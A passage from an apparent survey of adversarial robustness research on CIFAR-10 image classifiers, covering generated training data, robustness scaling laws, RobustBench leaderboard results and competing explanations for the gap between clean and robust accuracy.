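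The result was still important because the best network trained without external data had previously been almost nine points behind the best one trained with it, and many researchers took this as evidence that robustness required more photographs. DeepMind had now made up the difference with computation. The web photographs were, however, more valuable per image, since half a million of them had made a WRN-70-16 more robust than a million generated images did. But researchers can generate as many images as their computing resources allow. At 1,000 denoising steps per image, 100 million images would take 100 billion passes through the generator.

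The measured robust accuracy looks reliable. The best network scored 66.11% under the full AutoAttack suite and 66.10% under AA+MT, and the gradient-free Square Attack found no adversarial examples that the other attacks had missed.

In an appendix, Gowal and colleagues report training a WRN-28-10 on generated images alone and varying the number of images. More images generally helped, for both DDPM and BigGAN. Networks trained on DDPM images reached 58.43% on the CIFAR-10 test set, four points more than a network trained on the 50,000 real images. Adding the real images back raised this to the 60.73% in the table, so the real images contributed information the generator had not captured.

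They also tested these networks on 10,000 new images from the same generator. With a million DDPM training images, robust accuracy was about 64% on new DDPM images, 5.74 points higher than on CIFAR-10. Because the training and test images came from the same distribution, this figure shows how much a perfect generator could have achieved. Differences between generated and real images therefore account for only about six points of the network's errors on CIFAR-10. Most of the remaining errors must come from limited training images or network capacity, the training method, or images that are hard to classify robustly at all.

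## Better generators and scaling laws, 2022 to 2026

DeepMind reached 66.10% with images from a DDPM, and diffusion models improved quickly over the next two years. In early 2023, researchers at Wuhan University and Sea AI Lab tested whether better generators lead to more robust classifiers in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. They kept DeepMind's training recipe almost unchanged but used images from the elucidating diffusion model (EDM), which Tero Karras and colleagues had published in 2022.

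### A better diffusion model

EDM generates a CIFAR-10 image in about 20 denoising steps, while the DDPM needs 1,000. Its FID is 1.82, compared with about 3.2 for the DDPM, although people can't see a difference between the two sets of images. The researchers also conditioned the generator on a class and used that class as the pseudo-label instead of a classifier's prediction.

| Generator | Network | Generated images | Epochs | Clean | Robust |
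|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, 2021 | WRN-28-10 | 100 million | 2,000 | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| EDM | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| EDM | WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| DDPM, 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 100 million | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| EDM | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Both WRN-70-16 networks trained for the same number of epochs with the same batch size, so the 4.6-point gain took no extra training computation. Some of the gain probably came from generating images by class. In a smaller test with a million images, EDM gave 63.35% with the class specified and 62.45% without.

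Unlike DeepMind, the 2023 study varied the number of images and the length of training separately. These are the results for a WRN-28-10 after 400 epochs:

| Generated images | Robust, best checkpoint | Robust, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
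| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Half a million generated images were enough to remove robust overfitting at this training length, and going from one million to 50 million added only 1.2 points. Longer training helped much more. With 20 million images, robust accuracy rose from 63.69% after 400 epochs to 67.31% after 2,400. Without generated images, doubling the training length to 800 epochs made even the best checkpoint worse. A very large generated set therefore helps mainly by letting the network keep training without overfitting.

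To vary image quality, the researchers changed the number of denoising steps. A million images made in five steps had an FID of 35.54 and gave 57.78% robust accuracy. Ten steps lowered the FID to 2.48 and raised robust accuracy to 62.81%, and 20 steps gave the 63.35% in the tables. More than 20 steps made both FID and accuracy slightly worse. FID predicted robustness well when only the number of steps changed, although it had ranked generators of different types badly in 2021.

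The study also examined how much of DeepMind's gain on TinyImageNet came from training the generator on the much larger ImageNet. An EDM trained only on TinyImageNet raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%, while one trained on ImageNet raised it to 31.30%, so most of the improvement depended on photographs from outside TinyImageNet.

### A law for size, data and quality

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory investigated how much further the same method could improve robustness. They trained Wide ResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights. The training sets had 5 million to 100 million generated images each, and their FIDs ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. Almost every network saw each image only once, so the results measure the benefit of new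 images rather than repetition.

From these runs they derived a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from the resources used to train it. With their fitted constants, it reads:

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

B = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28)

E = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. E is the loss that remains however large the network and training set become. A worse generator has a higher E and a lower B, so adding more of its images stops lowering the loss sooner, and the loss levels off at a higher value.

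The team fitted the main constants to 40 runs with the best generator and the two FID exponents to runs with three other generators. The formula then predicted the losses for two generators left out of the fitting. It fitted poorly at an FID of 35.54, so they also tried a more complicated formula in which low image quality makes a network overfit earlier. In that formula, adding images from a poor generator eventually has almost no effect.

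To convert loss into accuracy, they fitted a straight line to the same experiments:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

This is accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about one point higher than under AutoAttack.

The formula can be checked against their largest network, a WRN-94-16 with 366 million weights. It trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, from three generators, the best of which had an FID of 1.65. The three terms are:

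- Network size: 366,000,000^0.24 is about 113.6, and 6.69 / 113.6 = 0.059.
- Data: B is 9.89 · 2.65^(−0.28) = 7.53, and 500,000,000^0.23 is about 100.2, which gives 7.53 / 100.2 = 0.075.
- Remainder: E is 0.48 · 2.65^0.16 = 0.561.

The predicted loss is 0.695, which gives a predicted accuracy of 1.2575 − 0.7496 · 0.695, or about 73.7% under PGD and 72.7% under AutoAttack. The network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, with 93.68% clean accuracy. The one-point difference is not surprising, since the published constants have only two or three digits. The team had also mixed in one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones, which the formula doesn't account for.

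About four fifths of the predicted loss is the remainder E, which neither a larger network nor more images from the same generators can reduce. Doubling both the network and the training set would take four times as much computation and add only about 1.5 points. A perfect generator, with an FID of zero, would add about 4.3 points at the original size.

### Dividing a computing budget

Training a larger network on more images costs more, so the law can also determine how best to divide a fixed budget. Bartoldson and colleagues measured the cost in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication, and found that it was close to

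C = 7,822 · N · D

Adversarially training a convolutional image classifier takes more compute than 6 · N · D, the usual estimate for language models. Part of the difference comes from adversarial training, which needs the equivalent of 27 forward passes per image, while ordinary training needs three. The ten PGD steps account for 20 of the 27. Most of the rest comes from convolution, which applies each weight at many positions in the image.

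Minimising the predicted loss for a given C, with images of FID 1.65, gives approximately

N* = 0.85 · (C / 7,822)^0.49

D* = (C / 7,822)^0.51 / 0.85

The two exponents are nearly equal, so network size and training data should grow at about the same rate as the budget increases. When the generated images are poor, more of the budget should go to the network. For the worst generator, a simpler analysis of the training curves gave exponents of 0.73 for the network and 0.27 for the data.

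The 2023 record network had 267 million weights and processed 100 million images, counting repeats, using about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. According to the formulas, the best use of that much compute is to train a network with about 95 million weights on 280 million images. The 2023 network was therefore much too large for the length of its training, as was DeepMind's WRN-70-16 of 2021, which had the same size and schedule.

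Bartoldson and colleagues tested the recommendation with a WRN-82-8, which has 79 million weights. Trained with as much computation as the 2023 record holder, it reached 71.59%, almost a point higher, and it needs less than a third as much computation to classify an image. The law also predicts that a network half the optimal size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training computation.

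In another run, they used only generated images and reached 71.7%. When DeepMind left out the real images in 2021, robust accuracy had fallen by more than two points. Better generators had evidently made the real images less important in the final training stage.

### A predicted plateau near 90%

With unlimited weights and unlimited perfect images, only the 0.48 in E remains, and the predicted accuracy is 1.2575 − 0.7496 · 0.48, or 89.8%. Using images from the best generator in the study lowers the limit to about 84%. Getting close to 90% would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs, which the team estimated would take 25,000 of the leading AI processors of the time 3,000 years.

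The compute estimate supports their conclusion that scaling alone is impractical, because that conclusion would hardly change if the estimate were off by a factor of a thousand. The value of the plateau is much less certain. The team's more complicated formula leaves a loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which converts to about 87% accuracy in the same way. Both plateau estimates assume that the linear relationship between loss and accuracy continues far beyond the accuracies any network has reached. The experiments covered only Wide ResNets trained with one recipe, so a different architecture could have a different limit.

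### Attacked images that change class

A plateau below 100% could result from an error in the formula or from attacked images that are impossible to classify correctly. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three team members classified the attacked versions, marked each answer as high or low confidence, and then did the same for the unmodified versions. GPT-4 also classified the attacked images.

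The three people's average accuracy on the attacked images was about 64%, roughly 25 percentage points lower than on the originals. GPT-4's was 44%. If people classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

The team called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four classifiers, including GPT-4, gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. For example, one attacked photograph of a horse looked like a dog. The other invalid images no longer showed anything clearly.

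For about 7% of the test images, a strong attack on a robust network found a change within the allowed radius of 8/255 after which people no longer saw the original class. This weakens the usual justification for that radius, that it leaves the true label unchanged. Without these 7% of images, the record network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%, and the estimate for people's robust accuracy would be 96.46%.

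The close match between the predicted plateau of 89.8% and the human estimate of 90.46% is weaker evidence than it looks. The attack searched for perturbations that fool the network, so the human figure does not measure how people would do against an attack aimed at them. The participants also misidentified more than a tenth of the unmodified images in the sample, so their errors were not all due to the attack. All three were on the research team and knew CIFAR-10 well. The examples are good evidence that invalid images exist, but 7% is a rough estimate.

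Training can also produce such images. In one example, the ordinary 10-step training attack altered an image of a horse so that it looked to people like either a horse or a dog, but the network still had to learn "horse" as the only right answer.

### Vision transformers and diffusion features

Until 2024, Wide ResNets produced nearly all the best results on CIFAR-10. Vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches and compare every patch with every other, usually need more training images than CIFAR-10 provides. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) showed that generated images could make up for the shortage. The team used patches of 2 by 2 pixels and the 50 million EDM images from the 2023 study.

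| Network | Weights | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, 2023 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

(One table in the paper gives the last result as 74.94%.)

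At equal training length, the smaller transformer was slightly more robust than the WRN-70-16 and used only 56% as much computation per image. A new optimiser, Lion, was essential for the transformers but doesn't explain their advantage, because training a WRN-28-10 with it raised robust accuracy by only 0.11 points.

The transformers depended heavily on generated images. In 1,000-epoch runs, a ViT-B/2 had 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack when trained on CIFAR-10 alone, 73.77% with 90% generated images, and 73.56% with only generated images. The PGD results are also a reason for some caution about the record. With the standard mix of 80% generated images, the 1,000-epoch network had 73.52% accuracy under PGD, but a network trained twice as long had only 71.31% under AutoAttack. PGD therefore overestimated the accuracy of these transformers by at least two points, about twice its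 usual overestimate for Wide ResNets. The paper reports no attack stronger than AutoAttack, so an attack designed for these networks could lower the 74.97% further.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, used a diffusion model for more than its images. While removing noise, the model computes internal features that describe what the picture shows. The researchers froze the EDM and trained the classifier so that its own features for an attacked image would resemble the EDM's features for the same image with a little noise:

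L = L_AT − λ · similarity( p(h(x + δ)), d(x_t) )

L_AT is the usual adversarial training loss, h gives the classifier's features, and d gives the EDM's. The small network p maps between the two kinds of features, and λ weights the extra term. The EDM is used only during training, so it doesn't slow the classifier at inference.

Huang's group reports higher clean and robust accuracy across several architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including when training used generated images. The method still needs adversarial training. A simple classifier that used the EDM's features without it resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but was much less robust than adversarially trained networks.

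### The leaderboard in April 2026

On 2 April 2026, the WRN-94-16 from the scaling-law study led RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. It had already been first in October 2024, according to a list that Croce and colleagues published with their software. The vision transformers did not appear on the leaderboard. These were its first eight entries:

| Entry | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known | Generated images | Added component |
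|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% | 300 million | None |
| WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% | 300 million | Feature filter |
| WRN-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% | 300 million | None |
| RaWRN-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% | 50 million | None |
| WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% | 50 million | None |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 70.08% | 69.71% | 50 million | Second network |
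| RaWRN-70-16 with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% | 50 million | Feature filter |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% | 68.06% | 50 million | Second and mixing networks |

The adversarially trained networks in all eight entries used generated images and no external photographs. MixedNUTS and adaptive smoothing combine such a network with an ordinary ResNet-152 earlier trained on external photographs, which explains their high clean accuracy. The RaWRN, a Wide ResNet with a modified design, improved on the standard WRN-70-16 by only 0.38 points.

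MeanSparse, a filter added to a finished network, suppresses small variations in the network's internal features around their means. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to raise the record to 75.28%. But the filter interferes with the gradients that an attacker needs, and an adaptive attack that computed gradients through a smoother approximation of the filter reduced accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network. The same happened with the RaWRN and, on the RobustBench table for CIFAR-100, with the 2023 WRN-70-16. In all three cases, the filter had appeared to raise accuracy by more than one point.

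An older entry, which added a component based on differential equations to DeepMind's 66.56% network of March 2021, shows the problem even more clearly. AutoAttack measured its robust accuracy at 71.28%, but perturbations computed on DeepMind's original network and transferred to the new one lowered this to 64.20%. AutoAttack was still reliable for plain adversarially trained networks, but much less reliable for networks with such additions.

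DeepMind's 66.56% network was still the best one on the list that had trained adversarially on web images. It was in eleventh place.

On CIFAR-100, the 2023 WRN-70-16 still led in April 2026 with 42.67% accuracy under AutoAttack, eight points above DeepMind's best result with generated images, but Wu and colleagues reported 44.07% for their large transformer.

### Progress per year and per unit of computation

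The record rose 7.6 points, from DeepMind's 66.10% in October 2021 to 73.71% in April 2024, or about three points a year. First place on the leaderboard then did not change for two years, so the average from October 2021 to April 2026 is 1.7 points a year. If the transformer's 74.97% is included, the rate from late 2021 to early 2025 is about 2.6 points a year.

These gains required very different amounts of computation. The table compares the computation used to train each classifier with that used for DeepMind's 2021 network, excluding what was used to train the generators and produce the images.

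| Network | Year | AutoAttack | Images processed | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, DDPM images | 2021 | 66.10% | 100 million | 1 |
| WRN-70-16, EDM images | 2023 | 70.69% | 100 million | 1 |
| WRN-82-8 | 2024 | 71.59% | About 340 million | About 1 |
| WRN-94-16 | 2024 | 73.71% | 500 million | 6.9 |
| ViT-L/2 | 2025 | 74.97% | 500 million | About 9 |

The estimate for the ViT-L/2 is rough because it relies on the relative training speeds of the two transformers. At the speed its developers reported, the run would have taken about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI processors.

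Better images and a better choice of network size added 5.5 points of robust accuracy with almost no increase in training computation. The next 2.1 points took about seven times as much computation. These improvements also raised clean accuracy, so the gap between clean and robust accuracy narrowed only slightly, from 22.6 points for DeepMind's 2021 network to 20.0 for the WRN-94-16 and 20.8 for the ViT-L/2.

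## Explanations for the gap between clean and robust accuracy

DeepMind's best network of 2020 classified 91.10% of unmodified test images correctly and 65.88% under attack, a gap of 25.22 points. Gowal and colleagues also used the same recipe to train a smaller network, which classified 62.80% correctly under attack. Comparing the two networks gives a rough idea of how much larger a network would have to be to close the gap if nothing else changed.

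The smaller network, a WRN-28-10, has 36 million weights. The larger one, a WRN-70-16, has 267 million, or 7.4 times as many. That is 2.89 doublings in size for a gain of 3.08 points:

3.08 / 2.89 = 1.07 points per doubling

25.22 / 1.07 = 23.6, or about 24 doublings

Twenty-four doublings would multiply the size by 17 million and give a network with about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ weights.

This calculation is not a forecast, because two points can't show whether the gains shrink as networks grow. An error of half a point in the measured gain could put the answer anywhere from 20 to 28 doublings, a more than 200-fold difference in network size. The paper also doesn't specify which web images the smaller network trained on. If it used Carmon and colleagues' set, the right comparison is with the WRN-70-16 trained on that set, and the answer rises to about 32 doublings. The smaller network also had lower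 clean accuracy, at 89.48%, so the larger one narrowed the gap between clean and robust accuracy by only 1.46 points. At that rate, closing the gap would take 50 doublings.

Twelve networks that DeepMind trained with a simpler recipe provide a partial check on the slope. With web images, a WRN-34-20 with 186 million weights had robust accuracy 2.49 points higher than the WRN-28-10. That is 1.05 points per doubling of the number of weights, so the slope is plausible over this range. But the gains were uneven. At a depth of 28 layers, raising the width multiplier from 10 to 15 added 1.40 points, while raising it from 15 to 20 added only 0.09, although it increased the number of weights by more than three quarters.

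Adding more generated images gave diminishing returns. In the 2021 experiments by Gowal and colleagues, using 100 times as many images and five times as many epochs added 2.52 points. Even if the whole gain came from the images, each doubling of the number of images added only 0.38 points on average.

None of this explains why the gap exists. There are five main explanations, and different observations would favour each of them.

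| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Too little data | The network is much more robust on its training images than on new ones, and additional photographs reduce the difference |
| Too little capacity | With plentiful data, a network is not robust even on its training images, and a larger one is |
| Inherent trade-off | Robust networks stay less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images, however much data both have |
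| Irreducible error | All good classifiers, including people, fail on the same attacked images |
| Poor training method | Another method gets better results from the same photographs and the same network |

### Too little data

The early results fit this explanation well. Mądry and colleagues' network was far more robust on its training images than on test images, as one would expect if Schmidt and colleagues' result for the Gaussian model also held for photographs. Adding images from the web to the training data later helped considerably.

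The generated images of 2021 make it harder to defend the simple explanation that the gap comes from a lack of photographs. They raised a WRN-70-16's robust accuracy by nine points without any new photographs, so that lack can't have caused those nine points of error.

Adding the web images to the 100 million generated ones would test whether real photographs still help. A large further gain would show that CIFAR-10 lacks information that robust classification needs. If there were no gain, the web images probably helped in 2019 and 2020 for the same reason as the generated ones, by keeping the network from overfitting a small training set.

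### Too little capacity

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) gave a theoretical reason why robust networks might need to be very large. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. If a function outputs +1 for one class and −1 for the other, an attacker must move an input by at least 1/L before the output reaches zero, so a small L guarantees robustness.

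Suppose that a function with p adjustable weights fits n training examples, each a list of d numbers, and that the labels contain random noise of variance σ². If its mean squared error on the training set is below σ² by a margin g, the function has partly fitted the noise. Then, with high probability and ignoring constants and logarithms,

L ≥ (g/σ) · √(nd/p)

Keeping L constant therefore takes on the order of nd weights, while fitting the labels takes only about n.

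The proof starts with a single function and random labels of +1 and −1. In many dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant has nearly the same value on almost all inputs, a property of the input distribution called isoperimetry. Such a function can't easily be near +1 on half of the examples and near −1 on the rest. This limits the chance that it fits one example, and the chance that it fits all n is at most about exp(−nd/L²), where d is the input dimension and L is the Lipschitz constant. A network with p weights can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is about exp(p − nd/L²), which is negligible unless p is at least nd/L².

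The theorem assumes isoperimetry (or a mixture of distributions that each have it), label noise, moderately sized weights, and a function that varies smoothly with its weights. Distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a large one, is not a practical way around the bound. Early stopping might avoid the bound, because the theorem doesn't apply if training ends before the network fits the noise.

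Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments on MNIST, and stressed that the comparison was highly speculative. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy on the 60,000 digits jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 weights and reached about 95% at three million. Because digits vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could, Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150. This gives an nd of one to ten million weights, compared with 47 million if all 784 pixels are counted. The same reasoning for ImageNet gave 10 to 100 billion weights, while robust ImageNet networks at the time had at most about one billion.

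"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" gives no estimate of the network size needed for CIFAR-10. Its formula requires roughly nd parameters, where n is the number of training images and d is their effective dimension. If d is 3,072, the number of values in each image, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or 154 million, which lies between the sizes of DeepMind's WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16. If d is assumed to be 30, nd is only 1.5 million, far fewer parameters than either network has. Adding half a million web images multiplies either figure by 11. Whether a network is large enough by this formula can therefore depend on the dimension one assumes.

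Even a reliable value of nd would not show whether network size explains the gap. The law gives a size that is necessary for robustness but may not be sufficient. It also uses Euclidean distance, while DeepMind's main threat model limits the change to each pixel separately. Most importantly, the law relates network size to training error and smoothness, whereas the gap concerns robust accuracy on test images. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between these quantities "a fantastic open problem".

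Later theory weakened the case for very large networks. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the isoperimetry assumption and obtained a lower bound of order √(n/p) on the Lipschitz constant L, under which about n weights might be enough. They pointed out that networks with about a million weights can fit the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images robustly. They also proved that L must be at least of order n^(1/d) for any number of weights, so an extremely large dataset can rule out a smooth fit. This second bound hardly matters for CIFAR-10, because with 3,072 dimensions n^(1/d) is only 1.006 even for 100 million images.

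More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took up the open problem. Because the labels are noisy, no function can have an expected test loss below σ². A smooth function that fits the noisy training labels exactly has a robust training loss of at most (Lρ)², where ρ is the perturbation radius. The difference between its robust test loss and its robust training loss is therefore at least

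σ² − (Lρ)²

With σ² = 0.04 and Lρ = 0.1, for example, the difference is at least 0.03. For the class of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the smoothness bound is again of order n^(1/d). For functions with a small loss, the bound also depends on the perturbation radius. This connects smoothness to robust test error, but the difference it guarantees can't exceed the label noise. It therefore does little to explain why a network fails on a third of a fairly clean test set, and it doesn't estimate how many weights would help.

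DeepMind's experiments are better evidence that capacity matters. In 2019, a 34-layer network trained with added web images had low robust accuracy even on its training images. In 2021, replacing a ResNet-18 with a WRN-70-16 added 6.5 points without generated images and 7.6 points with 100 million generated images. On ImageNet, at a radius of 4/255, five million generated images added 0.86 points for a ResNet-152 but only 0.18 for the smaller ResNet-50. Larger networks thus make slightly better use of additional data.

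In DeepMind's experiments, even small networks became almost perfectly robust on images generated by BigGAN, so the size a network needs evidently depends on how varied the images are. Insufficient capacity can therefore explain only part of the gap between clean and robust accuracy.

### An inherent trade-off

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, even with unlimited data. The label y is +1 or −1. The first input feature equals y with, for example, 95% probability and −y otherwise. Each of d further features equals ηy plus random noise of size 1, where η is small. Each of these d features is nearly useless alone, but their average predicts y well.

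With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average for positive examples is centred on 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 2η = 0.06 can move the centre to −0.03, which makes the sign wrong 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.06 can't reverse the sign of the first feature, whose value is +1 or −1.

An input whose first feature points to the positive class while the others point to the negative class could be an unmodified negative example with a misleading first feature, or a positive example that an attacker has altered. Only 5% of negative examples look like this without an attack, but 95% of positive examples can look like this under attack. A classifier that answers "negative" classifies those negative examples correctly but misclassifies the altered positive ones. In general, a classifier with a clean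 error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 0.95/0.05 · δ, or 19δ. With 99% clean accuracy, it can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and with 96% at most 76%.

A classifier that uses only the first feature scores 95% with or without an attack. In this problem, giving up one point of clean accuracy, from 96% to 95%, can therefore raise robust accuracy by 19 points. The tradeoff was much less favorable for DeepMind's networks. With web images, TRADES lost about two and a half points of clean accuracy to gain one point of robust accuracy. The mechanism that Tsipras and colleagues described may help explain why robust networks do worse than ordinary ones on clean images, but it doesn't account well for the 25-point gap between one network's clean and robust accuracy.

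Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, objected that a trade-off of this kind depends on classes that lie very close together or overlap. They measured the distance from each CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest training image of another class, defined as the largest difference in any pixel value. The smallest distance was 0.212 between training images and 0.220 between test and training images. An attacker with a radius of 0.031 can bring two images closer by only 0.062.

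They then proved that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust whenever the classes are far enough apart. This classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. If a cat image is at least 0.212 from every member of the other classes, an attack that moves it by at most 0.031 still leaves it at least 0.181 from all of them, so the classifier still labels it a cat.

This classifier needs to know every possible member of each class. With only the training images, it becomes an ordinary nearest-neighbour rule, and the measurements don't imply that a new cat is closer to a training cat than to a training dog. Two images can also be far apart by this measure because just one of their 3,072 values differs a lot. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their measurements don't guarantee perfect robustness on the underlying distribution, but the measurements do show that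 the CIFAR-10 images themselves don't force a trade-off at the usual radius. Yang and colleagues blamed the training methods, which produced smooth networks that generalised badly, and found that dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, narrowed the difference between training and test accuracy.

A lack of data could also produce a trade-off that looks inherent. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) gives an example in which the robust solution is a staircase, while ordinary training learns the overall line from a few labels. The staircase does worse on clean inputs until the training points cover the whole line. The difference shrinks as the training set grows, and pseudo-labeled points remove most of it. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that, in linear regression, robust self-training reaches the best possible robust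 error without increasing clean error. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, self-training with web images improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every number of labels tested.

Tsipras and colleagues had seen the opposite trend. In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were few, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it when they were plentiful. The two sets of results may differ because they cover different amounts of training data. A network trained on very few images benefits from any restriction on what it can learn, but this benefit disappears long before there are enough images to learn a good robust classifier.

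DeepMind's 2020 results favour the finite-data account at the larger end of the range. Without web images, its adversarially trained WRN-28-10 had 84.85% clean accuracy, about 11 points below an ordinary network of the same size. With web images it had 90.93%, about 5.5 points below the 96.4% that Carmon and colleagues reached with ordinary training on such images. By 2025 a large vision transformer combined 95.76% clean accuracy with about 75% robust accuracy. The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training had thus become small, but the gap between clean and robust accuracy was still more than 20 points. The case for an inherent trade-off would be stronger if an ordinarily trained transformer kept clearly higher clean accuracy than the adversarially trained one, however many of the same generated images both received.

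### Irreducible error

Some of the remaining error might be unavoidable for any classifier. Suppose an attacker can change a cat image and a dog image into the same picture. A classifier has to give that picture one label, so it fails on at least one of the two originals. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) uses this idea to derive a minimum error. If two classes have 100 images each and contain 30 separate pairs like this, every classifier gets at least 30 of the 200 images wrong under attack, or 15%. Finding the largest set of such pairs is an optimal-transport problem, which means matching the members of two distributions to minimize the sum of a given function over the pairs. If the classifier is unrestricted, the best bound obtained this way is exact.

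The bound is zero for the CIFAR-10 images because a nonzero bound would require two images of different classes within 0.062 of each other, and Yang and colleagues found none closer than 0.212. They noted that earlier optimal transport calculations had also given zero at typical radii.

The error on all possible photographs can be above zero even when the bound on 60,000 images is zero. The relevant quantity is the Bayes-optimal error, the lowest error any classifier could achieve with full knowledge of the distribution. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives formulas and lower bounds for this error under attack.

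An attack can raise the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. Suppose a single measurement is centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best classifier uses the sign and is wrong 2.3% of the time. If an attacker can shift the measurement by 0.5, the centres move to +0.5 and −0.5, and the best possible error rises to 15.9%, which no amount of data or computation would lower. For photographs, however, this calculation requires a model of how the images of each class are distributed, and the result is only as accurate as that model.

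More direct evidence comes from a human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, in which about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images no longer clearly showed their original class after an attack on the 2024 record network. This conflicts with the assumption, in DeepMind's 2021 theory, that no realistic image lies within one perturbation of a realistic image with a different label. It is consistent with the measured separation between classes, because an attacked horse can look like a dog without resembling any particular dog in the dataset.

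If a similar share applied to DeepMind's best network of 2021, ambiguous images would account for about a fifth of its 33.9% robust error. The 2025 transformer was almost nine points more robust under AutoAttack, so if that measurement holds up, at least that much of the error was avoidable. Finding out how much of the rest was avoidable would require attacking several very different robust networks separately and checking whether they fail on the same images, and whether people also misread the attacked versions.

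### A poor training method

The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from keeping the photographs and the network fixed. These are DeepMind's results for a WRN-28-10 whose only source of real images was CIFAR-10:

| Training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 2020 baseline | 50.80% |
| TRADES, weight averaging and SiLU | 54.44% |
| The same with CutMix | 57.50% |
| The same with 1 million generated images, without CutMix | 60.73% |
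| The same with 100 million generated images and longer training | 63.38% |

Better use of the same photographs added 12.6 points, compared with 7.6 for adding web images to the baseline, though the result in the last row required much more computation.

The original method's weakness could come from PGD's approximate search for perturbations. But more steps brought diminishing returns with web images too. Going from eight steps to sixteen raised robust accuracy only from 57.93% to 58.87%, so longer searches of the same kind are unlikely to close much of the gap. A different kind of search could still find worse perturbations that PGD always misses. Attacking the training images with a much stronger method than the one used in training would test this. If robust accuracy dropped sharply, the search would be at fault, but if the network failed only on new images, the problem would be generalisation.

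Robust overfitting suggests that poor generalisation contributes to the gap. When DeepMind trained a network for too long with web images, its robust accuracy fell while its clean accuracy stayed at about 91%. But networks trained on large generated datasets hardly overfit and still have a gap of about 20 points, so overfitting can't be the main cause of the remaining gap.

Researchers often cite human vision as proof that a better method must exist. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that a classifier can be both accurate and robust because people supply the labels for the datasets and small perturbations don't affect their perception. Tsipras and colleagues had been more cautious, noting that people are less accurate than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models rely on fragile features that people ignore. The comparison is also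 uneven because nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system to search for a perturbation that would fool them.

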